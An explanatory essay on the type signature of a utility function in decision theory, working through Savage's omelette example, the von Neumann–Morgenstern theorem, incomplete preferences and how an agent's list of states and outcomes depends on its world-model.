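# The type signature of a utility function, and why it depends on a world-model

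## A utility function as a mapping from states to numbers

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each way things might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The agent is usually a person, but it can be a family, a company, a country, or anything else that chooses among options.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists today mostly use it for a measure of preference. The preferences need not be selfish. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on a lavish dinner has a utility function that ranks the donation above the dinner. The modern theory goes back to an essay Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, which revived the idea. According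 to Thoma's *Decision Theory*, Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) then set out decision problems in the form that is now standard.

Much of this literature is about when the numbers exist and how much one can infer from them. But assigning a number to each way things might turn out first requires a list of those ways. It is not obvious where an agent gets such a list, or whether it could have one without some model of the world it lives in.

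### Reading u : X → ℝ

A utility function can be written as u : X → ℝ, where u is the function's name, X is its *domain* (the set of things it accepts as input), and ℝ is the set of real numbers (every number on the number line, including fractions and negative numbers). The function takes any member of X and returns one real number. Similarly, if X is a set of people, a function h : X → ℝ can map each person to a height in centimetres. Each person has exactly one height, which other people may share.

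Programmers call a line like this a *type signature*. It states what a function takes in and what it returns. It doesn't specify which number goes with which input, so two agents with opposite tastes can have utility functions of the same type. But it does determine which things can be assigned a utility at all. If X is a set of breakfasts, u(porridge) is a number, but u(Tuesday) is undefined, and learning more about the agent's tastes wouldn't give it a value.

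A utility function's numbers represent an agent's preferences, which can be written down without numbers as a *preference relation*. This is the set of all pairs of items in which the agent likes the first at least as much as the second. For a cook who likes an omelette best, then toast, then nothing, the set contains (omelette, toast), (omelette, nothing) and (toast, nothing), along with each item paired with itself, since anything is at least as good as itself.

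A utility function *represents* the relation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines the term, if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the pair (x, y) is in the set. For this cook, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would do. Some sets of pairs have no such function. If a cook strictly preferred omelette to toast, toast to nothing and nothing to omelette, the function would have to satisfy u(omelette) > u(toast) > u(nothing) > u(omelette), which is impossible. Utility is ordinal if the numbers represent only the order of the options, and cardinal if they represent something more. The distinction starts to matter when the numbers are averaged, as in expected utility theory.

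An agent that assigns 8 to chocolate ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 0 to no ice cream wants chocolate, not some further thing called utility that the chocolate brings. Arbital's *Utility function* uses this example to warn against thinking of utility as a substance the agent is after. The agent also need not have the numbers in its head. If it assigned 8.1 to chocolate, it would make the same choices among the gambles in Arbital's example, so those choices cannot show which of the two functions it has, or whether it has an explicit one at all.

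### Outcomes, states of nature and acts

An agent that knew the result of each option could choose the one whose result has the highest number. Most agents do not know this, and Savage dealt with their uncertainty by dividing a decision into three kinds of object.

An *outcome* is any item that the utility function ranks. Savage calls outcomes "consequences" and includes anything that may happen to the person, from money and health to the approval of friends and the will of God. A *state of nature* is a way that things outside the agent's control might be. *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* (Briggs, 2014) describes states of nature as "up to the world". Exactly one of them obtains, and the agent may not know which. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to each state of nature. If S is the set of states of nature and X is the set of outcomes, an act is a function f : S → X. *Notes on Savages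 Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson, 2014) uses the same notation, but with a different letter for outcomes. Savage treats two acts as the same if they lead to the same outcome in every state of nature.

The word "state" is ambiguous. People often say that an agent has preferences over "states of the world", meaning the things the utility function ranks. Savage uses the same phrase for something the agent assigns a probability to but does not rank. (Outcomes, he suggests, are "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world".) Longer names distinguish the two senses. A *state of nature* is what lies outside the agent's control. A *world-state* is an outcome that describes the whole world, at a time or over its history, in as much detail as a given model allows. A world-state in which somebody sits down to a six-egg omelette also determines whether the sixth egg was good, so it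 includes both the state of nature and the act.

Whether a fact is a state of nature or an outcome can depend on the agent. In an example from *Decision Problems*, rain is a state of nature to a farmer but an outcome to a shaman with a repertoire of rain dances.

*Expected utility* is a number for an act. For each state of nature, one takes the utility of the outcome that the act yields there and multiplies it by the probability of that state. Then one adds up the results:

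EU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

The sum runs over every state of nature s in S. The outcome of the act in that state is f(s), the utility of that outcome is u(f(s)), and the probability the agent assigns to s is P(s). Under expected utility theory, the agent should choose an act with the highest total.

| Object | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Act, f | a state of nature | an outcome |
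| Utility function, u | an outcome | a real number |
| Probability, P | a state of nature | a number from 0 to 1 |
| Expected utility, EU | an act | a real number |

The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it leaves the walker dry but encumbered whatever the weather, an outcome with utility 5, so the expected utility of taking it is 5. Leaving it at home means getting wet (utility 0) if it rains and being dry and free (utility 10) if it does not, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella. When an act yields the same outcome in several states of nature, as taking the umbrella does, one can add the probabilities of those states and multiply the sum by the outcome's utility.

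Some authors define a utility function on pairs of states and actions instead of on outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic utility arguments for probabilism (2011), for example, a utility function takes a state of the world and an action. It gives the same number as Savage's u(f(s)), but without first mapping the state and action to an outcome.

Savage started from preferences among acts because he wanted a test based on what people decide, and he distrusted their answers to introspective questions. He derived preferences among outcomes from *constant acts*, which lead to the same outcome in every state of nature. An agent likes outcome x at least as much as outcome y if it likes the constant act that yields x at least as much as the constant act that yields y. This is consistent with the expected utility formula. When f(s) is x in every state, each term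 of the sum is P(s) · u(x), and the probabilities add up to 1, so EU(f) is u(x).

This procedure produces a representation of the agent's choices, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cautions that the probabilities and utilities derived from preferences in this way need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires.

### Savage's omelette

Savage's illustration is a breakfast, the example from his book that later writers took up. Eight pages later the book also describes a businessman wondering whether to buy some property, although *Savage's Omelet* (Jeffrey, 1977) called the breakfast its only example.

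A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. The cook must either use the sixth egg in the omelette or waste it, and can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to check it first, or throw it away without looking. The outcomes in the table are Savage's, but he gave no numbers, so the utilities in brackets are made up for the arithmetic.

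| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, and five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed (7.5) | five-egg omelette (8) |

With these numbers, washing a saucer lowers the cook's utility by one unit, and wasting a good egg lowers it by half a unit. Losing the whole breakfast is much worse than either.

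The table has two states of nature and six outcomes, which allow 6 × 6 = 36 different functions from states to outcomes. Savage's preference relation is defined over all 36, although the cook can perform only three. One of the other 33 is the constant act that produces a six-egg omelette whether or not the sixth egg is rotten.

Let p be the probability that the egg is good. The expected utility is 10p for the bowl, 9p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 2p for the saucer, and 7.5p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 0.5p for throwing the egg away.

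| Probability that the egg is good | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 7.55 | bowl |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 7.6 | saucer |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 7.85 | throw away |

Using the bowl and using the saucer have equal expected utility when 10p = 7 + 2p, at p = 0.875. Above that, the cook should break the egg straight into the bowl. Using the saucer and throwing the egg away have equal expected utility at p = 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.875, checking the egg in the saucer is worth the extra washing-up, and below 0.4 the cook should throw the egg away.

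So a cook who learns that the eggs are older than the box suggested, and lowers the probability that the egg is good from 0.9 to 0.8, should use a saucer. The news doesn't change the function u, which still assigns 10 to a six-egg omelette and the same values as before to the other five outcomes.

Savage's theory assumes that utilities are independent of beliefs. *Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) lists this among the theory's stringent conditions. How desirable an outcome is must not depend on the state of nature in which it occurs or on the agent's beliefs about those states, and the beliefs must not depend on the agent's desires. Bradley reports that Ken Binmore calls this Aesop's principle, after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The omelette example satisfies the principle easily, because a saucer is the same bother to wash whatever was in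 the egg. The principle is harder to satisfy when somebody is buying health insurance, because the same income may be worth more, or less, to a person who has fallen ill. The omelette example therefore shows that a coherent theory can keep u and P separate, but not that every agent's utilities stay fixed when its beliefs change.

### State space and probabilities

The cook's view of the egg is a very small *world-model*, which is an agent's representation of the world. Its *state space* determines which states are possible and which count as different; the cook's has two, good and rotten. Its probabilities are the agent's degrees of confidence in those states, such as 0.9 and 0.1. A world-model can also include how acts change the probabilities, but Savage doesn't need this, because he requires the states of nature to be independent of what the agent does and puts the effects of acts in the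 table of outcomes.

Going from 0.9 to 0.8 changed the probabilities but not the state space. Savage also considers a cook whose state space is too small because the cook is not sure whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelette. Savage replaces the two states of nature with four, which combine whether the egg is good or rotten with whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette.

Suppose the egg is good with probability 0.8, and the cook thinks an omelette has a 0.5 chance of surviving a rotten egg, independently of whether this egg is good. If a surviving omelette counts as an ordinary six-egg omelette, the bowl now yields that outcome with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The bowl's expected utility rises from 8 to 9, which is higher than the saucer's unchanged 8.6. The cook's choice has changed again, even though u still assigns the same six numbers to the same six inputs.

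But the cook might consider an omelette with a rotten egg in it a different breakfast from one without, even if it is edible. In that case there is a seventh outcome, and u assigns it no number. Changing the probabilities of "good" and "rotten" could not have revealed this gap, because in the old table breaking a rotten egg into the bowl always resulted in no omelette.

The signature u : X → ℝ contains neither the state space S nor the probabilities P. Someone still has to list the elements of X, though, and the seventh breakfast was added only after the cook allowed for a state of nature in which it could happen. Which of these two parts of a world-model, if either, does a utility function need?

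## Ordinal and cardinal rankings

A utility function u : X → ℝ assigns a real number to each option in X, and these numbers can contain more information than the agent's preferences do. An agent that assigns 10 to one breakfast and 5 to another prefers the first. Whether it prefers the first "twice as much", and whether that phrase means anything, depends on what else the agent has ranked.

### Which rankings have a utility function

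A utility function can represent a preference relation only if the relation is *complete* and *transitive*. It is complete if, of any two items, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. It is transitive if an agent who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. The relation must have both properties because the ordering of the real numbers (≥) has them. *Preference and Utility* (2018), an economics lecture from the University of Pittsburgh, assumes both and discusses what else a utility function requires.

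If X is finite, it requires nothing else. We can assign each item the number of items in X that it is at least as good as. For the cook's options of omelette, toast and nothing, this again gives 3, 2 and 1.

Counting can fail when X is infinite, because an item may be at least as good as infinitely many others. But if X is *countable*, meaning that its members can be listed as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, we can give them weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Define u(x) as the total weight of the items that x is at least as good as, which never exceeds 1. If x is at least as good as y, it is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If x is strictly better than y, then u(x) also includes the weight of x itself, which u(y) does not, so u(x) > u(y).

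Some rankings of larger sets are complete and transitive but have no utility function. The standard example is a *lexicographic* ranking of the plane, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. Suppose each item is a pair of real numbers (s, m), where s is an amount of safety and m an amount of money. The agent always prefers more safety, and considers money only when two items are equally safe.

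If a function u represented this ranking, then u(s, 1) would be greater than u(s, 0) for every level of safety s, and we could pick a fraction between the two. If t is a higher level of safety than s, then even (t, 0) is better than (s, 1), so the fraction for t would be larger than the fraction for s. Every real number s would then have a different fraction. This is impossible because the fractions are countable and the real numbers are not, so no function u can represent the ranking.

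*Chapter 1, Consumer Theory* quotes the economist Charles Blackorby's remark that a lexicographic agent makes no trade-offs and is indifferent only between an item and itself. The lack of ties does not rule out a utility function. Someone who just wants more money is never indifferent between two different sums, and u(m) = m represents that person's preferences. A lexicographic ranking that puts safety before money has no utility function when there are uncountably many levels of safety, because each level would need a separate interval on the number line and there is not room for them all. If safety came only in whole-number levels and money only in amounts from 0 to 1, the function u(s, m) = s + m/2 would represent the ranking.

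Gérard Debreu avoided this problem by requiring the ranking to be *continuous*, meaning that for every item x, the set of items at least as good as x and the set of items no better than x are both closed. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every converging sequence of its members. Debreu proved that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of the plane, or of a space with any finite number of dimensions, has a continuous utility function. The lexicographic ranking is not continuous. The items (1, 0), (1/2, 0), (1/3, 0) and so on are all safer than (0, 1) and therefore better, but they converge to (0, 0), which is worse than (0, 1).

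Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a utility function to represent a ranking. If an agent wants some money but doesn't care how much, its ranking is discontinuous at zero, but a function that assigns 0 to no money and 1 to any positive sum represents it.

### What an increasing transformation preserves

If one utility function u represents a ranking, many others do too. If f is *strictly increasing*, meaning that larger inputs always give larger outputs, then f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), so f(u(x)) represents the same ranking. The cook's 3, 2 and 1 could be replaced by their cubes, 27, 8 and 1, or by 1000, 2 and −5. Utility is ordinal when all of these assignments count as the same information.

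An ordinal ranking is enough for an agent that knows exactly what each option leads to. *Rationality preferences and utility theory* describes such an agent choosing among foods: it ranks them, rules out the ones it can't have and takes the best of the rest. How much it prefers one food to another makes no difference. In 1934 the economists John Hicks and Roy Allen argued that economics should drop cardinal utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they wanted to rid the subject of psychological hedonism. But Ramsey had already shown how to use preferences among gambles to represent magnitudes of preference with numbers, and von Neumann and Morgenstern did so again in 1944.

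### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A *lottery* over X assigns probabilities, summing to 1, to finitely many outcomes in X. *VNM Theorem*, by abramdemski, defines lotteries recursively. An outcome is a lottery, and so is any probability distribution over a finite set of lotteries. A coin toss whose prize is a ticket to a second coin toss is therefore a lottery, and the theory treats it as the same as a single lottery with the probabilities multiplied out.

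Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern an agent's preferences among all the lotteries over X. In the modern textbook version there are four, where A, B and C stand for any lotteries:

- *Completeness*: the agent likes A at least as much as B, or B at least as much as A. A cook who can have either toast or a one-in-three chance of an omelette prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A cook who prefers toast to a coin toss for an omelette, and the coin toss to a cracker, prefers toast to a cracker.
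- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. A cook who prefers an omelette to toast, and toast to food poisoning, would find an omelette with some particular risk of food poisoning exactly as good as toast.
- *Independence*: if A is better than B, it stays better when the agent faces the same additional chance of C either way. A cook who prefers an omelette to toast also prefers "omelette on heads, nothing on tails" to "toast on heads, nothing on tails".

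Continuity here is a condition on probabilities, unlike Debreu's, but it excludes a similar kind of agent, one with lexicographic preferences. A cook who gave avoiding food poisoning absolute priority over everything else would refuse the omelette at any risk above zero.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u : X → ℝ such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

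Σ L(x) · u(x) ≥ Σ M(x) · u(x)

where L(x) and M(x) are the probabilities of outcome x under each lottery. In other words, the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

One can construct the function from the agent's preferences. Suppose X has a best outcome and a worst one, and the agent is not indifferent between them. Assign them utilities 1 and 0. By continuity, for any other outcome x there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Let u(x) = p. By independence, one can replace every prize in a lottery L with its equivalent gamble on the best and worst outcomes. This reduces L to a single gamble that yields the best outcome with probability Σ L(x) · u(x). The agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so it prefers lotteries with a higher sum.

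The only arbitrary choices were the 1 and the 0. Someone who assigned c to the best outcome and a lower number d to the worst would get v(x) = d + (c − d) · u(x). This is a *positive affine transformation* of u, which means multiplying by a positive number and then adding any number. The theorem therefore makes utility unique up to a positive affine transformation, which is what economists usually mean by "cardinal". (Ethan Bolker's theorem for utilities of propositions gives a weaker kind of uniqueness.)

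Suppose the cook's utilities are 0 for no breakfast, 0.6 for toast and 1 for an omelette, and the cook can choose either toast or a fair coin toss between an omelette and no breakfast.

| Scale | Nothing | Toast | Omelette | Coin toss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | toast |
| u³ | 0 | 0.216 | 1 | 0.5 | coin toss |
| 10u + 3 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 8 | toast |

Cubing the utilities preserves the order of the three breakfasts but reverses the choice. Multiplying them by 10 and adding 3 preserves both the order and the choice, but changes the ratios between utilities, since 1 is 1.67 times 0.6 while 13 is only 1.44 times 9. So "twice as good" is meaningless on these scales unless one specifies a zero. Ratios of intervals are meaningful because this rescaling preserves them. The step from toast to an omelette is two-thirds of the step from nothing to toast on both the first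 scale (0.4 against 0.6) and the last (4 against 6). Arbital also compares intervals in its ice-cream example, where the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the step from no ice cream to vanilla.

The three gambles in that example couldn't reveal whether chocolate had a utility of 8 or 8.1, but a finer gamble can, such as a 62% chance of chocolate and otherwise nothing. This gamble has an expected utility of 4.96 if chocolate is worth 8 and 5.02 if it is worth 8.1. Vanilla is worth 5 in both cases, so an agent who values chocolate at 8 would keep the vanilla, and one who values it at 8.1 would gamble.

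### Cardinal utility and the set that an agent ranks

Ordinal and cardinal utility functions have the same signature, u : X → ℝ. An ordinal function represents a ranking of X, while a von Neumann–Morgenstern function represents a ranking of all lotteries over X, written L(X). Expected utility, EU : L(X) → ℝ, assigns numbers to those lotteries. If the cook had ranked only the three breakfasts, toast could have had any utility between 0 and 1. The 0.6 comes from the cook's preferences among lotteries, which already contain probabilities.

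These probabilities need not be the agent's own beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated them as objective chances, whereas Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey treated probabilities as degrees of belief. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, the odds are part of the description of what the agent is ranking. A cook needs to understand what a 30% chance of an omelette is, but doesn't need a view on whether the sixth egg is rotten. Two cooks who disagree about the egg could rank every lottery over breakfasts identically, and so have the same cardinal utility function. In Savage's theory, the descriptions of the acts don't include odds, so the probabilities in the expected utility formula have to come from the agent's beliefs.

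There may be ways to get cardinal numbers without starting from lotteries, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, knows of only three proposals. Two of them assume that well-being is happiness. One counts the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, which only works if there are finitely many. The other would use a physical quantity that already has a scale, such as the firing rate of some type of neuron, if happiness turns out to depend on one.

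The third proposal uses outcomes that have several parts, such as health, housing and food. Debreu showed that if at least three parts matter, and the agent's preferences over any group of parts don't depend on the rest, then (given continuity) a sum of separate utilities represents the ranking and is unique up to a positive affine transformation. This result needs no probabilities, but Greaves doubts that real goods are independent in this way. A large house may matter more to someone too ill to leave it. Lotteries are therefore not the only possible source of cardinal utility, but they are the only one in general use. The third proposal also needs more than a bare list of outcomes.

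### Strength of preference

The cook's 0.6 for toast could measure how much the cook wants toast, or it could mean only that the cook would trade toast for anything better than a 60% chance of an omelette. If one cook is fond of toast and another finds it dull but hates to gamble with breakfast, they still have the same von Neumann–Morgenstern function as long as they make the same choices among lotteries.

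Some of the theory's founders insisted on the narrower reading. *Expected utility* (2002) quotes Savage's warning against confusing von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". *Utility*, a chapter in a set of notes on decision theory, takes the broader view that an outcome's utility measures how much the agent wants it, whether out of pleasure, duty, terror or love.

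The question matters most when somebody wants to add up the utilities of different people. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about a fixed group of people. He assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries, and an overall ranking, satisfy the expected utility axioms. He also assumed that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and that it is better overall if it is also better for someone. Harsanyi showed that one can then choose a von Neumann–Morgenstern function for each person so that the expected sum of these functions represents the overall ranking. He took this as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being.

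Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's result is about sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, not sums of well-being. Suppose a person's well-being from nothing, toast and an omelette is 0, 0.216 and 1, the cubes of the breakfast utilities 0, 0.6 and 1. Harsanyi's sum then adds up the cube roots of people's well-being. Giving toast to someone who has nothing raises this sum by 0.6, while upgrading someone else from toast to an omelette raises it by only 0.4. A utilitarian would choose the upgrade, because it produces more than three times as much well-being.

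Harsanyi replied that Sen was proposing to use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to evaluate policies while refusing to call them welfare, and compared this to camouflage. Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have thought a quantity has no meaning without a way to measure it, while Sen thought introspection could give it meaning. She rejects both positions. The first would make even "mass" meaningless, since nobody can define it by measurement without using other theoretical terms, such as "force". The second would let anyone give content to a made-up word by claiming to intuit when it applies.

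Greaves herself thinks "well-being" was not a precise enough word for Sen and Weymark's question to have an answer. Suppose a mover asks whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The movers all agree on which packages are bigger, but they haven't settled whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. If nineteenth-century talk of well-being was like this, Harsanyi made a vague term precise, and there was no second quantity for him to confuse with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Greaves also thinks his choice of scale was sensible, because rankings of lotteries reflect how important each improvement is, whereas a count of brain states might not.

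She calls this conclusion tentative and concedes that the critics would be right if "well-being" already referred to some other definite scale, such as the count of levels of happiness. She also accepts a separate objection to Harsanyi, that each person's utilities have their own unit, so the theorem supports at most a weighted sum of well-being. Sen himself agreed that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities matter for predicting choices under uncertainty. A theory of choice needs them only for that purpose, and can leave open whether they measure anything more.

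### Incomplete preferences

All of this assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two lotteries. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without this axiom in 1962, and found the axiom "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". *Utility* gives a reason to accept something close to it: a person has to make a single choice in the end, so moral, emotional and other motives must somehow combine into an overall ranking. But a person can also make that choice without having decided that one option is at least as good as the other.

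If an agent's preferences are incomplete, a set of utility functions can represent them in place of a single function. The agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* that preferences satisfying the other standard axioms can always be represented this way if the outcomes form a compact metric space, as any finite set of outcomes does. The set is unique only in a loose sense. For example, adding the average of two of its functions changes no preferences, because the average agrees with any comparison on which the two agree.

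Suppose the cook has two utility functions. Both assign 0 to nothing and 1 to an omelette, but one assigns 0.6 to toast and the other 0.4. The cook prefers toast to a 30% chance of an omelette, since both functions favour toast, and prefers a 70% chance of an omelette to toast. Between 40% and 60% the functions disagree, so the cook has no preference. This differs from indifference, because a cook who was indifferent between toast and a 50% chance of an omelette would prefer a 51% chance to toast. This cook can't compare toast with either chance. The cook can still rank nothing, toast and an omelette, so only the cardinal information is missing.

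At exactly 40%, one function favours toast and the other gives a tie, so by the rule above the cook strictly prefers toast. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) identifies which incomplete preferences can be represented by a compact set of utility functions that each preserve strict preferences as well as ties. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2019) drops transitivity and continuity too. It shows that independence and the requirement that every lottery is at least as good as itself are enough for a more complicated kind of expected utility representation.

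One can also combine the cook's two functions into a single function that takes the same inputs but outputs a list of two numbers, u : X → ℝ², with u(toast) = (0.6, 0.4). Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered a function like this but did not develop the idea. The two numbers might belong to different people. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) points out that a decision maker may be a group whose members each have a utility function.

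When the agent has to supply the probabilities itself, incomplete preferences can also come from incomplete beliefs. Suppose Savage's cook has a single utility function but can't say whether the sixth egg is good with probability 0.8 or 0.9. The bowl has the higher expected utility at 0.9, and the saucer at 0.8. If the cook prefers an act only when it has the higher expected utility at both probabilities, the cook can't rank the bowl against the saucer.

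## Where the states and outcomes come from

Savage lists the six possible breakfasts for his cook. Blume, Easley and Halpern point out in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) that ordinary choices don't come with such a list. Someone deciding whether to buy 100 shares of IBM or leave the money in the bank isn't given a table of states and outcomes. In Savage's account, the person works out the states while thinking the problem over. Later decision theorists came to treat the states as part of the problem's description, so in practice the theorist or experimenter supplies them.

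This causes trouble when an experimenter tests whether people maximise expected utility. The experimenter describes a choice in words, translates it into a table, and checks the subject's answers against the table. If the answers don't fit, the subject may not be maximising expected utility, or may have had a different table in mind. Blume and colleagues complain that such an experiment tests both hypotheses at once and can't separate them.

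### How much detail an outcome needs

Suppose the cook counts only eggs and ignores the washing up. The six outcomes become three, with utilities of 10 for six eggs, 8 for five and 0 for none. The egg is good with probability 0.9.

| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six eggs (10) | no eggs (0) | 9.0 |
| Break into saucer | six eggs (10) | five eggs (8) | 9.8 |
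| Throw away | five eggs (8) | five eggs (8) | 8.0 |

When the outcomes included the dirty saucer, the bowl scored 9 and the saucer 8.8. Without it, the bowl still scores 9, but the saucer scores 9.8. The cook's beliefs about the egg are the same in both cases, and both sets of preferences are consistent.

Changing the three numbers can't fix this. In the egg-counting table, if the cook prefers five eggs to none, the saucer does as well as the bowl when the egg is good and better when it is rotten. The saucer is therefore the better choice unless the egg is certain to be good, in which case the two acts tie. A function on {six, five, none} can't represent a cook's dislike of washing up.

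Too much detail does less harm. If the cook distinguished a blue saucer from a white one, the two outcomes with a saucer to wash would become four, and u could assign the same number to both colours. No choice would change, but the cook would have more to rank, because Savage's theory requires a preference between any two functions from states to outcomes. With two states, going from six outcomes to eight raises the number of these functions from 36 to 64.

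### Small worlds and the grand world

An agent could try to avoid leaving out anything important by considering the world in full detail. Savage called the world at that level of detail the *grand world*, and a simplified version of it a *small world*. Each state of a small world combines many states of the grand world. "The sixth egg is good" is one state to the cook, but it covers every way the rest of the world might be while the egg is good. Small-world outcomes also leave some uncertainty unresolved. A six-egg omelette is an outcome to the cook, but in the grand world making one is an act whose result depends on further facts, such as whether the guest who eats it is allergic to eggs.

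Savage illustrated the choice between the two with a pair of proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". Ken Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the proverbs to distinguish small worlds, where you can always look before you leap, from large worlds, where you can't cross some bridges until you come to them. Savage thought that each proverb was right in its own place, and said it was "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every world as small.

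The arithmetic supports his claim. Twenty yes-or-no questions about the world produce 2²⁰ states, just over a million, and an act must have an outcome in each.

Binmore thinks that Savage's restriction also follows from Savage's view of where probabilities come from. People start with hunches, which probably conflict. A person imagines each thing she might learn later, asks what she would then believe, and revises her hunches until they fit together. Savage revised his own answers this way after the French economist Maurice Allais caught him making an inconsistent pair of choices. Once the hunches agree, a single probability function can summarise them. But the method requires a list of everything she might learn. If something happens that was not on the list, she has never considered what to believe in that case, and the usual rule for updating probabilities won't make up for it.

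Many later Bayesians have applied Savage's theory to worlds of any size, and Binmore argues that this leaves out the part of the work Savage did not formalise. Binmore describes the second half of Savage's book as an attempt to develop different ideas for large worlds, and says that people who know of it usually call it a failure. Savage gave a different account of its purpose in the preface to the second edition. He wrote that he had set out to justify popular statistical methods in terms of personal probability, but had to admit, for one method after another, that he had not found a justification. He counted minimax rules, which pick the act with the least bad worst case, among the ill-founded methods. On either account, Savage was left without a theory of choice for large worlds that he still believed in.

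A small world can also leave out details that matter. The cook who counted only eggs had two states and three outcomes, few enough to think through before acting, and still chose an act that a cook who minded washing up would regret. Savage's restriction rules out worlds that are too big to think through, but it gives no way to decide which details are safe to drop.

*Rationality, decisions and large worlds* (Drechsler 2012) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that don't fit into a small world. Under *ambiguity*, the agent can't settle on one probability function, like the cook who can't choose between 0.8 and 0.9. Under *option uncertainty*, the agent doesn't know which outcome an act would have in a given state. Under *state space uncertainty*, the agent's list of states is incomplete, so something unforeseen can happen.

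Savage handled option uncertainty by adding states, as he did for the cook who wasn't sure whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelette. That works if the cook can say what the missing fact is. Drechsler instead models option uncertainty directly, and shows that an agent who dislikes it, and has none about the status quo, will tend to stick with the status quo. On this view, an apparent bias toward the status quo could be a reasonable response to not knowing what the alternatives would lead to.

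### Building states from acts and outcomes

A state of nature is supposed to be a description so complete that anyone who knew it would know the result of every act. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, therefore argues that theorists should derive states from acts and outcomes instead of assuming them. Let A be the set of basic acts and C the set of outcomes. A state is then a function s : A → C, which assigns an outcome to each act. If two background conditions lead to the same outcome for every act, they count as one state, because the difference between them could never matter to a choice.

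The omelette example has three acts, and Karni counts five outcomes instead of six. A cook who throws the egg away unopened never finds out whether it was good, so Karni merges "five-egg omelette" with "five-egg omelette, and one good egg destroyed". There are 5³ = 125 functions from acts to outcomes, but most describe impossible states, such as one in which throwing the egg away leaves a saucer to wash. Two outcomes are feasible for the bowl, two for the saucer and one for throwing the egg away, which leaves 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states.

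| Act | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | six-egg omelette | no omelette | no omelette |
| Break into saucer | six eggs, saucer to wash | five eggs, saucer to wash | six eggs, saucer to wash | five eggs, saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette | five-egg omelette |

Savage's states "good" and "rotten" are s₁ and s₄. In s₂ and s₃, the cook would call the same egg good after breaking it into one dish and rotten after breaking it into the other, which can happen if the cook sometimes misjudges eggs. Savage excluded these states by drawing a table with only two columns. In Karni's version, the cook can exclude them by giving them probability zero.

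Merging the two five-egg outcomes is harder to defend. Earlier, throwing away a good egg had utility 7.5 and throwing away a rotten one 8, so the cook minded the waste even without seeing it. Suppose the merged outcome has utility 8. If the egg is good with probability 0.45, the first cook uses the saucer, which has expected utility 7.9, compared with 7.775 for throwing the egg away. Karni's cook throws the egg away, because that now has utility 8. The unobserved waste therefore affects an observable choice. A single outcome could replace both only if its utility were 8 − 0.5p, where p is the probability that the egg is good, but in Savage's theory utilities don't vary with beliefs.

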